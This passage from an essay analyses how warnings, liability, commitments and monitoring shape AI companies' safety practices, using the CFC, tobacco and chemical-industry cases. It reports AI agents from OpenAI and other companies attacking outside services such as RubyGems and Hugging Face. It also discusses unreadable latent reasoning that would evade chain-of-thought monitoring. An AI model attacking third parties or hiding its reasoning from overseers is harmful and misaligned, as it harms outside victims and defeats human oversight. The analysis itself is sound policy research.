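| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

If the developer could pay in full, the comprehensive measures would be cheapest, at $400 million including damages. With the cap, the basic measures are cheapest, at $60 million. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law partly because a developer that took reasonable care might owe nothing, which rewards extra care. On his figures, negligence law could make the advanced measures worthwhile, at $50 million, if a court accepted them as reasonable, but it couldn't make a purely self-interested developer spend $200 million.

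Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing, since a test that finds a fault creates evidence that the company knew about it. A public warning weakens ignorance as a defence, because under the reasoning in Borel's case a company should already know what experts have published. But a general warning doesn't reveal whether a particular model has the fault, so a company might still prefer not to find out, and hope that nobody can later prove a test would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this burden of proof when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

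### Pressure that can arrive before a verdict

Customers can react within days. A business that builds its own services on an AI model also has a legal reason to react, because product liability can extend to companies that sell a product as well as those that make it. Observer warns that a supplier's promise to cover such claims doesn't prevent a lawsuit and almost certainly has a cap. A bank that has read a warning about untested models therefore has good reason to ask how its supplier tested the model it uses. But if the bank would need a year to change suppliers, the supplier may not take the question very seriously.

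Employees can refuse to do the work, or resign, on the same day. Their written objections can become evidence later, as the claims about OpenAI's safety staff suggest. Employees who own shares in their company lose money if its value falls, which may keep some of them quiet. Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic with a public warning, pledged to donate his equity.

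The same newsletter covers Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Investors can sell a listed company's shares within seconds, and American law requires the company to disclose important risks. Once a danger is well known, the company has less excuse for omitting it, and shareholders can sue if they were misled. But shareholders can't be relied on to restrain the company, because they also profit if it gets ahead by skipping tests.

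In SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk*, a security specialist proposes that insurers price the risks of AI. Insurers usually reconsider their prices once a year, and the history of asbestos suggests that they can act long before the courts. By 1918, 55 years before the Borel ruling, American and Canadian life insurers were generally refusing to cover asbestos workers. But this penalised the workers and cost the manufacturers nothing. To influence an AI developer, an insurer would have to raise the price of the developer's own liability cover.

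Regulators tend to be slower, but they can stop every company at once, including one that ignores its customers and has no insurance.

### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellants in most spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from rays that cause skin cancer. Spray cans accounted for about half of worldwide CFC use.

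That November, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for an immediate ban. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) describes one of the studies behind the concern, in which Harvard researchers predicted that ozone would fall by 10% within 15 years if people kept using the gases at the same rate. The commission rejected the petition in July 1975 for lack of evidence.

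In the hit television comedy *All in the Family*, a character picked up his wife's hair spray and called it a killer. Anyone who saw the episode could assume that many neighbours had seen it too. Sales of spray cans fell well before any federal ban. A commonly quoted figure is a drop of almost two-thirds, but accounts do not always specify whether this covers all sprays or only those containing CFCs.

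In June 1975 SC Johnson, the country's fifth-largest maker of sprays, announced that it had stopped using CFCs. By the company's own account, its chief executive, Sam Johnson, said its scientists thought the theory "may be possible". An executive elsewhere in the industry urged him to wait for a longer study. SC Johnson says in an anniversary press release that it also stopped selling sprays in several countries where it had no alternative to CFCs, and left the British antiperspirant market, which it had led.

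Both accounts come from the company and flatter it. In the United States, the change was probably much less of a sacrifice. Propane and butane were highly flammable but cheaper than CFCs, and pump sprays and roll-ons needed no propellant. Outsiders knew this too. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record that a witness told lawmakers in April that manufacturers could use another gas.

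Some of the companies that switched early may have been preparing for a ban, so it is hard to say how much consumers achieved on their own. Oregon banned CFC sprays the month of Johnson's announcement. But according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, a federal task force put off its own decision that month, so national rules were far from certain. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory but advised the government to delay regulation. Two agencies proposed a phase-out anyway a month later. Any company that switched after that could have been responding to the coming law.

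Federal agencies ordered a phase-out of CFCs in aerosol sprays in March 1978. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), it covered "non-essential" uses such as deodorants, hair sprays and household cleaners. From October, manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most sprays, and later deadlines applied to the sprays themselves. The ban forced the remaining companies to switch and stopped the others from going back to CFCs once the public lost interest.

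The same warning had much less effect on other uses of CFCs. Du Pont, which supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, didn't commit to a complete phase-out until 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Manufacturers were still using the gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, for which substitutes were harder to find. They were also using them in spray cans outside the United States, even though cheap substitutes were available there too. Cheap substitutes therefore weren't enough without pressure from consumers or regulators, but we can't tell from these sales abroad which kind of pressure mattered more in America.

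### Cigarettes and the "Frank Statement"

In 1950, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men who were in hospital for other reasons. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported similar findings in the United States the same year. In 1953, they and Adele Croninger painted mice with cigarette tar, and 44% of the mice developed skin cancer. Between 1952 and 1954, the number of cigarettes smoked per American adult fell by about 9%.

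In December 1953, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The companies wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were harmless. They also promised to pay for research and did, but much of it had little to do with whether cigarettes cause cancer.

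Like a warning, the advertisement relied on publicity, but for the opposite purpose. It appeared in hundreds of newspapers at once, so each reader could assume that most other people had also heard that the experts disagreed. Somebody who believed Doll and Hill could no longer count on colleagues, voters or jurors to believe them too. The danger was not common knowledge, even though nearly everyone knew about the warning. In a 1954 Gallup poll, about nine in ten Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about four in ten thought that it did.

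Cigarette consumption recovered, and by 1963 it was 12% higher per adult than in 1952. The Frank Statement doesn't fully explain the recovery, because nicotine is addictive and the companies also advertised heavily and promoted filters as safer. But the companies continued to rely on doubt. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

Outsiders took a long time to respond effectively. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and warning labels followed in 1966. Smokers began suing in 1954, but for more than forty years the tobacco companies paid no damages to any individual smoker. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public, and the campaign that began with the Frank Statement was part of the evidence.

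### Why the two cases ended differently

| | Spray cans | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other propellants, pumps and roll-ons, often cheap | None that kept the business as it was |
| Visibility to buyers | Good, once makers labelled cans as free of CFCs | Complete, but smokers couldn't see the damage |
| Industry | Many brands, but few makers of CFCs | A handful of companies sold nearly all cigarettes |
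| Speed of harm | Slow, and spread over everyone | Slow, and mostly borne by smokers |

S. C. Johnson could accept the warning about CFCs and go on selling the same products in different cans, which made it harder for the rest of the spray industry to argue that CFCs were indispensable. A tobacco company that accepted the warning about smoking would have been telling its customers to stop buying its main product. The speed of the harm doesn't explain the difference between the two industries, because the harm was slow in both cases. Public doubt from executives doesn't explain it either, because executives in both industries questioned the science.

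Restraint is easier to coordinate in an industry with few companies, but denial can be easier too. The tobacco companies agreed on a common position within weeks. The spray business had many brands, and a company could gain customers by departing from the industry's position. Two cases aren't enough to determine how much each condition mattered, but the Frank Statement would probably have been far less convincing if a leading cigarette maker had announced that the scientists were right.

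Like the tobacco industry, the AI industry has only a few leading companies. Its access to substitutes falls somewhere between that of the tobacco companies and that of Johnson. An AI company that keeps its outside tests can still sell the same model, as Johnson could still sell its polish, but only two months later.

### What outsiders can see inside an AI company

Outsiders can't punish a practice they don't know about. Suppose a company that skips the tests would face a penalty of 3 if outsiders found out, and there is a 20% chance that they will. The expected penalty is only 0.6. In the two-company prisoner's dilemma, restraint is possible only if the expected penalty exceeds 1, so the chance of discovery would have to be more than one in three.

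Skipping outside tests is easier to detect than most practices, because the testers know the company didn't invite them. But as Ramakrishnan points out, independent testers depend on developers for access to models, which gives them a strong motive not to annoy the developers. When a company changes how it trains a model, or uses one only internally, there may be no outside tester who could notice.

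Some practices come to light when they hurt somebody. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) write in *Suspicious Minds* that independent researchers discovered only recently that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. These attacks had victims outside the company who could report them. If a practice only makes a future disaster more likely, outsiders have nothing to report until the disaster happens.

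American states have begun to require developers to report safety incidents. But LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that these laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep. An investigator might therefore learn that a model caused harm but be unable to trace it to a shortcut in the model's development. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

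Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but don't answer to it in the usual way. These outsiders could reveal a dangerous practice before it harmed anyone, if they can see the relevant work and are free to talk about it. Employees can already see much of that work, and a warning that names the practice helps them recognize what would matter to a journalist or regulator.

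Companies that avoid the practice can also make it visible by announcing that they do, as Johnson did with its sprays. If four of the five AI companies published their outside test results, customers would ask why the fifth had not. Anyone could check Johnson's claim by analysing the gas in a spray can, but customers can't tell from using a model whether anyone tested it, so the results would have to come from the testers themselves.

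## How naming a danger can bring it closer

A warning that names a specific practice is more useful to courts and employees than a vague one, but it can also give the idea to a company that had never thought of it. This doesn't matter when companies already know about the practice. Every AI company knows, for example, that it could release a model sooner by skipping outside tests. It matters more when the practice is a technical method that few companies have tried.

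### Drawing attention to a method

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists ways in which true information can cause harm. One is an attention hazard, where pointing out an especially potent idea increases the risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has more methods to choose from than they can explore. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, they reveal that viruses may be more promising than explosives.

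AI companies want better models, not ways to do harm, and they have more ideas than they can test. A warning that a method will tempt them implies that it has some advantage.

This worry came up in September 2026 in a dispute about how AI models reason. Before they answer, leading models write out their intermediate reasoning in a chain of thought, which developers can check for signs of misbehaviour. A model could instead keep this reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read, which is called latent reasoning or, informally, neuralese. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly urged the industry to preserve readable reasoning. The news site The Information then reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, passed the same text through some of its layers several times, which lets a model do more computation without writing anything down.

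In the essay *What is neuralese?*, a critic of the design paraphrases some people at OpenAI, who responded to the protests by asking whether the critics were afraid of "manifesting" the thing they hated. The critic accepted some responsibility for spreading an idea that others might act on, but thought the people building such models had far more. Staff at the leading companies also knew much more about latent reasoning than the public did, in some cases because they were building it. Journalists, researchers and legislators needed the information to understand the risk and press for regulation.

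That is a good answer about the idea itself, since researchers had known about such designs for years and the 2025 warning cited a paper on a similar technique. But Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can encourage others to attempt it. A rival that had read the papers might still have doubted that the method was useful in a model of Astra's size, and The Information's report gave it a reason to think otherwise. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to this kind of reporting because it helps advanced techniques spread. The protests probably added little to the hazard, since the rivals who mattered would have seen the news anyway.

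Asking critics to keep quiet can also backfire. Bostrom points out that people who notice an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Revealing that others misbehave

Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park used to warn visitors that thieves were taking 14 tons of petrified wood a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such a warning encouraged theft by making it look normal. Over five weeks, they placed 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, with one of four signs at the start of each path. After two hours, they counted how many were missing. The 2,655 visitors who took part did not know they were doing so.

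| What the sign said | Pieces placed | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 300 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors left the wood | 300 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors removed the wood | 240 | 7.92% |

Visitors stole the most wood when the sign described past thefts and the least when it simply asked them not to remove wood. Cialdini and colleagues conclude that when misconduct is common, a campaign should stress that people disapprove of it rather than how many people do it.

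The evidence for this is fairly weak. Visitors took 19 pieces after reading about past thefts and 15 after reading about honest visitors, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .17). Every path in the experiment had a sign, so we can't tell whether even the worst sign led to more theft than no sign would have. The statistical tests also treated each piece as a separate decision, although one visitor could have taken several. Cialdini and colleagues do cite other campaigns that seem to have backfired. For example, participants in a university programme in which many young women described their harmful eating habits showed more symptoms of eating disorders afterwards than before.

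Companies have a stronger reason than tourists to copy misconduct, because a company can lose customers by being the only one to behave well. Bostrom uses the term "norm hazard" for information that disrupts the expectations on which a social norm depends. He also describes fictions that last only until the truth becomes common knowledge. Suppose each of the five AI companies has released one small update without outside tests, and each suspects the others have done the same. They may all keep treating outside tests as the rule until somebody publishes a list of the exceptions.

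Some people at OpenAI feared a similar effect from the news about Astra. Within hours of the report, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a 2023 model. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that a race caused by a false belief about OpenAI would be "incredibly stupid".

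Giving up readable reasoning could still be a rational choice for each company. Suppose a company in the assurance game will keep its model's reasoning readable only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is doing the same. It starts out 80% sure, but then a news report claims that the rival has stopped. Suppose such a report would appear 90% of the time if the rival had stopped and 30% of the time if it hadn't, since reporters can misread technical details. The company should now be 57% sure that its rival's model still has readable reasoning. It thinks the report is probably wrong, but 57% is below its threshold, so it gives up readable reasoning too. If the rival responds by doing the same, the report becomes true.

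Disagreement about where the line is makes false reports more likely. *categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* describes two definitions of neuralese used in the debate. Under the first, a model uses neuralese if it feeds any unreadable reasoning back into itself where it would normally feed back text. The second depends on how many steps the model takes without writing anything down. A company could stay within the second definition's limit while rivals using the first think it has broken the rule.

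Silence about a real breach would also do harm. It would protect the company responsible from its customers and regulators, and rivals might find out anyway. The alarm about Astra led Pachocki to publish a figure, and another OpenAI researcher, Tomek Korbak, said he would love the leading companies to commit to never training an unmonitorable model at the frontier. But OpenAI's figure can reassure rivals only if they believe it, and *What is neuralese?* points out that outsiders had no direct evidence for the company's claims.

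### Making the technology look powerful

Anyone who warns that a technology could end the world is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful. Investors and rivals might believe that claim and ignore the danger, even if the warning is sincere.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given the clearest testimony that warning about a danger has brought it closer. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the 2000s, had in his opinion done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic of his company, but he was well placed to know why he helped found it.

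Some people think the companies now use warnings this way on purpose. In September 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower development. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that some observers saw this as a ploy to make the models look more capable. Others suspected a bid to shut out competitors. Aiden Gomez, the founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, questioned whether a few dominant companies should define safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that companies wanting to slow down could simply do so, and that their requests for government help were requests for protection from competition.

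The companies had something to gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that both were seeking money from investors ahead of stock market listings, and that their warnings helped them shape the rules they would have to follow. Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction also drew attention away from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

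Hindustan Times replies that warnings have increased in line with the risk. That year, AI systems from several companies had independently attacked outside organisations, and Britain's AI Security Institute had accidentally done the same while testing a model. Anthropic told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than the calls for regulation, because it set back OpenAI's own work.

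Sacks's argument works only if a company would gain by slowing down alone. In an assurance game, a company that slowed down alone would lose, and it might reasonably ask for help getting its rivals to slow down too. Amodei also argues that the companies would need at least a waiver from competition law, because a collective slowdown could look like illegal collusion. But rules that slowed the leaders down could also keep smaller companies out, so a sincere warning can still lead to the result Gomez fears.

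### When everyone believes the same mistake

Common knowledge helps companies act together, but they may act together on a mistake. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) presents a model in which this happens even though everyone reasons perfectly. Each person wants to choose a number close to both an unknown true value and the numbers others choose. Everyone sees the same public estimate of the true value, and each person also has a private estimate, all with random errors.

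Private and public estimates both tell a person something about the true value, but the public one is a better guide to what others will choose, because they have all seen it. If the two are equally precise, someone who cares only about the truth would give them equal weight, while someone who cares three-quarters about matching others and one-quarter about the truth would give the public one 80% of the weight.

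Suppose the AI companies each rate the danger of a practice from 0 to 100, and a public warning overstates it by 20 points. If they care only about the danger, their ratings will be 10 points too high on average. If they mostly want to match one another, as in the example above, the ratings will be 16 points too high. The warning's error raises every company's rating, so it doesn't cancel out across the industry as errors in their private estimates tend to.

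Morris and Shin's formula gives how far people end up from the truth. In the table, the average squared error is scaled to equal 1 when there is no public estimate. An estimate's precision is one divided by the variance of its errors.

| Precision of the public estimate, compared with each private one | Error if people care only about the truth | Error if three-quarters of the weight is on matching others |
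|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| One-half | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Double | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Many readers took the model as an argument for saying less in public. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, objected that the model usually supports saying more. Making a public estimate more precise does harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as the private ones, whatever weight people put on matching others. He was writing about central banks, which put far more resources into their forecasts than any private forecaster. If public and private estimates are equally precise, publishing the public estimate is always better than withholding it.

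Morris, Shin and Tong, replying under the same title, accepted both points but added that publishing becomes harder to justify as people care more about matching others. If people put 95% of the weight on matching, a public estimate must be at least 90% as precise as a private one to be better than silence. They also showed that publishing the most precise estimate available can be the worse choice if it shares an error with the private ones, as might happen when everyone has accepted the same flawed conventional wisdom. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against publishing is considerably stronger if the authority can also act on the economy directly.

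The model probably overstates the harm a warning could do among AI companies. In the model, matching others has no value to society, because one person's gain is another's loss. But if all the companies keep their outside tests because a warning led each to expect the others to do so, the public may benefit even if the warning somewhat exaggerated the danger.

### Warnings that don't come true

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, because forecasters issue many warnings and can check each one. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes kill more people in places where a larger share of warnings have been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

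A later study, published in 2019 by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms didn't predict whether people said they would take shelter, and people's estimates of that share were unrelated to the true figure. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but they also depend on things that are hard to account for, such as how well homes are built. False alarms may therefore do some harm, but people don't simply stop listening to warnings.

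AI companies have had a well-known false alarm of their own. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since.

Warnings about AI are harder to judge than tornado warnings. Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, but a warning that changes what companies do can prevent the harm it predicted and so look like a false alarm.

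A warning about a small chance of disaster will also usually seem wrong in hindsight. Hindustan Times reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Suppose a reader thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should still think it 47% likely that the chance was 10%. But many people would probably conclude that Hubinger was wrong and take the next warning less seriously.

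### When the harm would outweigh the benefit

Drawing attention to a practice does most harm when a company that could use it hasn't yet considered it. Suppose four of the five AI companies know about a method, each with a 10% chance of adopting it in any year, and the fifth would never have thought of it. A warning halves the chance for each of the four, but the fifth learns of the method from it. If the fifth then has more than a 19% chance of adopting the method each year, the first adoption will on average come sooner than it would have without the warning. If all five already know of the method, a warning carries much less of this risk.

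News of a breach is most harmful when companies are holding back mainly because they trust one another to do the same, and that trust is only just strong enough. It is more likely to help when customers or regulators can quickly punish the company responsible, or when that company can prove the report wrong. Drafters can try to avoid the harm by condemning a practice without suggesting that it is widespread, but customers and regulators can't punish the company responsible if no one names it.

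A warning probably attracts the most money and competition when few people believe in the technology, as when DeepMind was looking for its first investors. By September 2026, investors hardly needed a warning to notice OpenAI or Anthropic. A warning against a particular shortcut also advertises a company's models less than a warning about human extinction does.

A mistaken warning does more harm than silence if the companies already have much more accurate information and care mainly about matching one another. This is plausible when outsiders warn about a method that only the companies have tested, especially if the signatories all relied on the same few papers. It is less plausible when the companies' researchers help write the warning and can check it against their own models.

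The risk from false alarms is greatest when a warning predicts a disaster by a specific date and gives no probability. A warning is easier to withdraw without discrediting the next one if it specifies what evidence would show the danger to be smaller than feared.

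## What a commitment would add

If all five AI companies sign a text calling it dangerous to skip outside tests, each still has to guess whether the others will keep using them. A commitment can reduce the guesswork and give each company more to lose by skipping the tests. Stronger commitments do more of both but are harder to obtain.

| Device | What rivals learn | What skipping the tests then costs | What it takes to obtain |
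|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The signatories think the practice is dangerous | Little, unless outsiders react | Agreement on a sentence |
| Unilateral promise | One company plans to keep its tests | Embarrassment, if anyone notices | A company willing to hold back alone |
| Conditional promise | A company will keep its tests if the others do | Embarrassment, but only while the others comply | Agreement on the condition and a way to see whether it holds |
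| Promise with outside checking | Whether each company is keeping its tests | Embarrassment that is hard to avoid | Access for inspectors whom the companies don't control |
| Law | Every company must keep its tests, including those that signed nothing | Fines, or a ban on selling the model | A legislative majority, a regulator and often years of work |

### What each device changes

In the two-company examples, a unilateral promise will hold whatever the rival does only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 2. In the assurance game, one such promise would be enough for both companies to keep their tests, because a rival that is certain the promise will hold does better by keeping its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would skip its tests and the company that made the promise would get 0. Without the promise, both would skip and that company would get 2.

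A conditional promise avoids this problem. Suppose each company promises to keep its tests if the other does, and breaking the promise lowers its payoff by 2, with no penalty if its rival skips too. The payoff from skipping alone falls from 5 to 3 and the others stay the same, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Each company still has to be two-thirds sure that the other will keep its tests. It would need much less trust if it could see the rival's choice before losing any customers. The promise is also more likely to lapse in a larger group. With four independent rivals, each 90% likely to keep its tests, a promise that lapses when anyone skips would lapse about a third of the time.

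Outside checking makes a penalty more certain. If inspectors raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 90%, the expected value of a penalty of 3 would rise from 0.6 to 2.7, enough to make a company keep its tests even if it were sure that its rival would not. But inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a company has slowed down its research. Hindustan Times mentions a proposal to sell every AI training chip with a second system that monitors its use, but setting this up would take time. Placing auditors inside companies is quicker. OpenAI promised to do this after Anthropic's Dario Amodei recommended it, so one company's proposal can lead to a rival's promise without a joint agreement.

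A law also binds the least cautious company, the one most likely to refuse to make a promise. Experts told Nolan that the AI companies want government-backed rules that hold all of them to the same standard at the same time. But laws take a long time to pass. In the earlier example, one eager company had a 40% chance of adopting the practice each year and the other four each had a 10% chance, which makes an 85% chance that at least one adopts it within two years. If the law takes that long, it will probably arrive after the first adoption. A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to adopt the practice.

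### Why organisers ask for less

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its 2023 Statement to 22 words. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about specific risks or remedies. Another reason, quoted by Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, was that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

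Altman had criticised the March 2023 letter because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed a sentence that had no technical detail and didn't call for a pause. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted the chief executives, since the text didn't limit what they could do later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also signed, explained in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* that the sentence "sounds true" both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default. Those two groups would want very different things from an AI company.

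Whether it is worth weakening a text so that more companies sign depends largely on what the least cautious company does after signing. Suppose the organisers can get either a bare statement from all five companies or a firm promise from the four cautious ones. The statement halves each signatory's yearly chance of adopting the practice, and the promise cuts it to 1%.

| What the organisers obtain | Average wait for the first company | Average wait for the third company |
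|---|---|---|
| Statement from all five, and all respond | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Statement from all five, but the eager company ignores it | 2.0 years | 12.0 years |
| Promise from the four cautious companies | 2.4 years | 59 years |

The statement delays the first adoption longer than the promise does only if it influences the eager company. Such influence is doubtful if Meyer is right about why chief executives sign, because the text they signed let them carry on as before. The promise is much better at keeping the practice rare. But the 59-year figure depends on four companies keeping their promise for decades after a rival has stopped testing, and companies have abandoned promises under less pressure.

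### Responsible Care

Promises are easier to test in the chemical industry than in AI, because American factories have to report their pollution. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, including continual reductions in waste, but each set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

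King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

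Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That method can detect an effect only through companies that joined or left during the period, which left little data for the estimate. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

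The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have drawn outside attention to non-members. They also found that companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, which fits the suspicion that some joined to shield themselves from scrutiny.

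Later research supports the pessimistic reading on pollution but not on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

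One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of its pollution harms other people. A promise may be enough to help a company do what is already in its interest. If so, a promise would help AI companies avoid faults that drive away their customers more than it would help them avoid dangers to everyone.

Responsible Care made certification by independent inspectors mandatory from 2005, but this didn't clearly improve the results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports no significant effect on accidents either, using data on 1,460 facilities. An inspector who certifies a management system may confirm that a company has the right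 procedures without checking whether its pollution has fallen.

The American nuclear power industry had more success with a similar programme, according to research that King and Lenox cite. The industry's association inspected plants itself and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. An AI company might likewise take an auditor more seriously if the auditor reported to somebody who could stop a release.

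### How AI companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their 2023 commitments, using 30 indicators. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores understate compliance to an unknown degree. The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, but the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything, and secrecy about security can be sensible. A high score also doesn't prove that a promise worked, because the company might have done the same things without it. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether companies had kept them or whether the promises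 had changed what companies did.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised something easier to check. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they were to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every part of the promise in public by the deadline. It gave six of them an F and none more than B-. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, when 20 had signed. The promise probably encouraged some companies to publish, since anyone can notice a missing document and that is embarrassing, but several had begun publishing such policies before Seoul.

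Publishing a policy is much easier than obeying one that requires a company to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could have affected the grades, but they matter less here because anyone can check the change by comparing old and new policies.

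Anthropic's change is the clearest case. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was unilateral, so a rival could exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and it is not surprising that Anthropic abandoned it as competition grew. Other companies made similar changes, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that some of the companies' newer policies depend on what competitors do.

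If two evenly matched companies each promise to pause only when well ahead, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to stop together. A promise to pause if the rival pauses would at least give each company a reason to want the other to agree.

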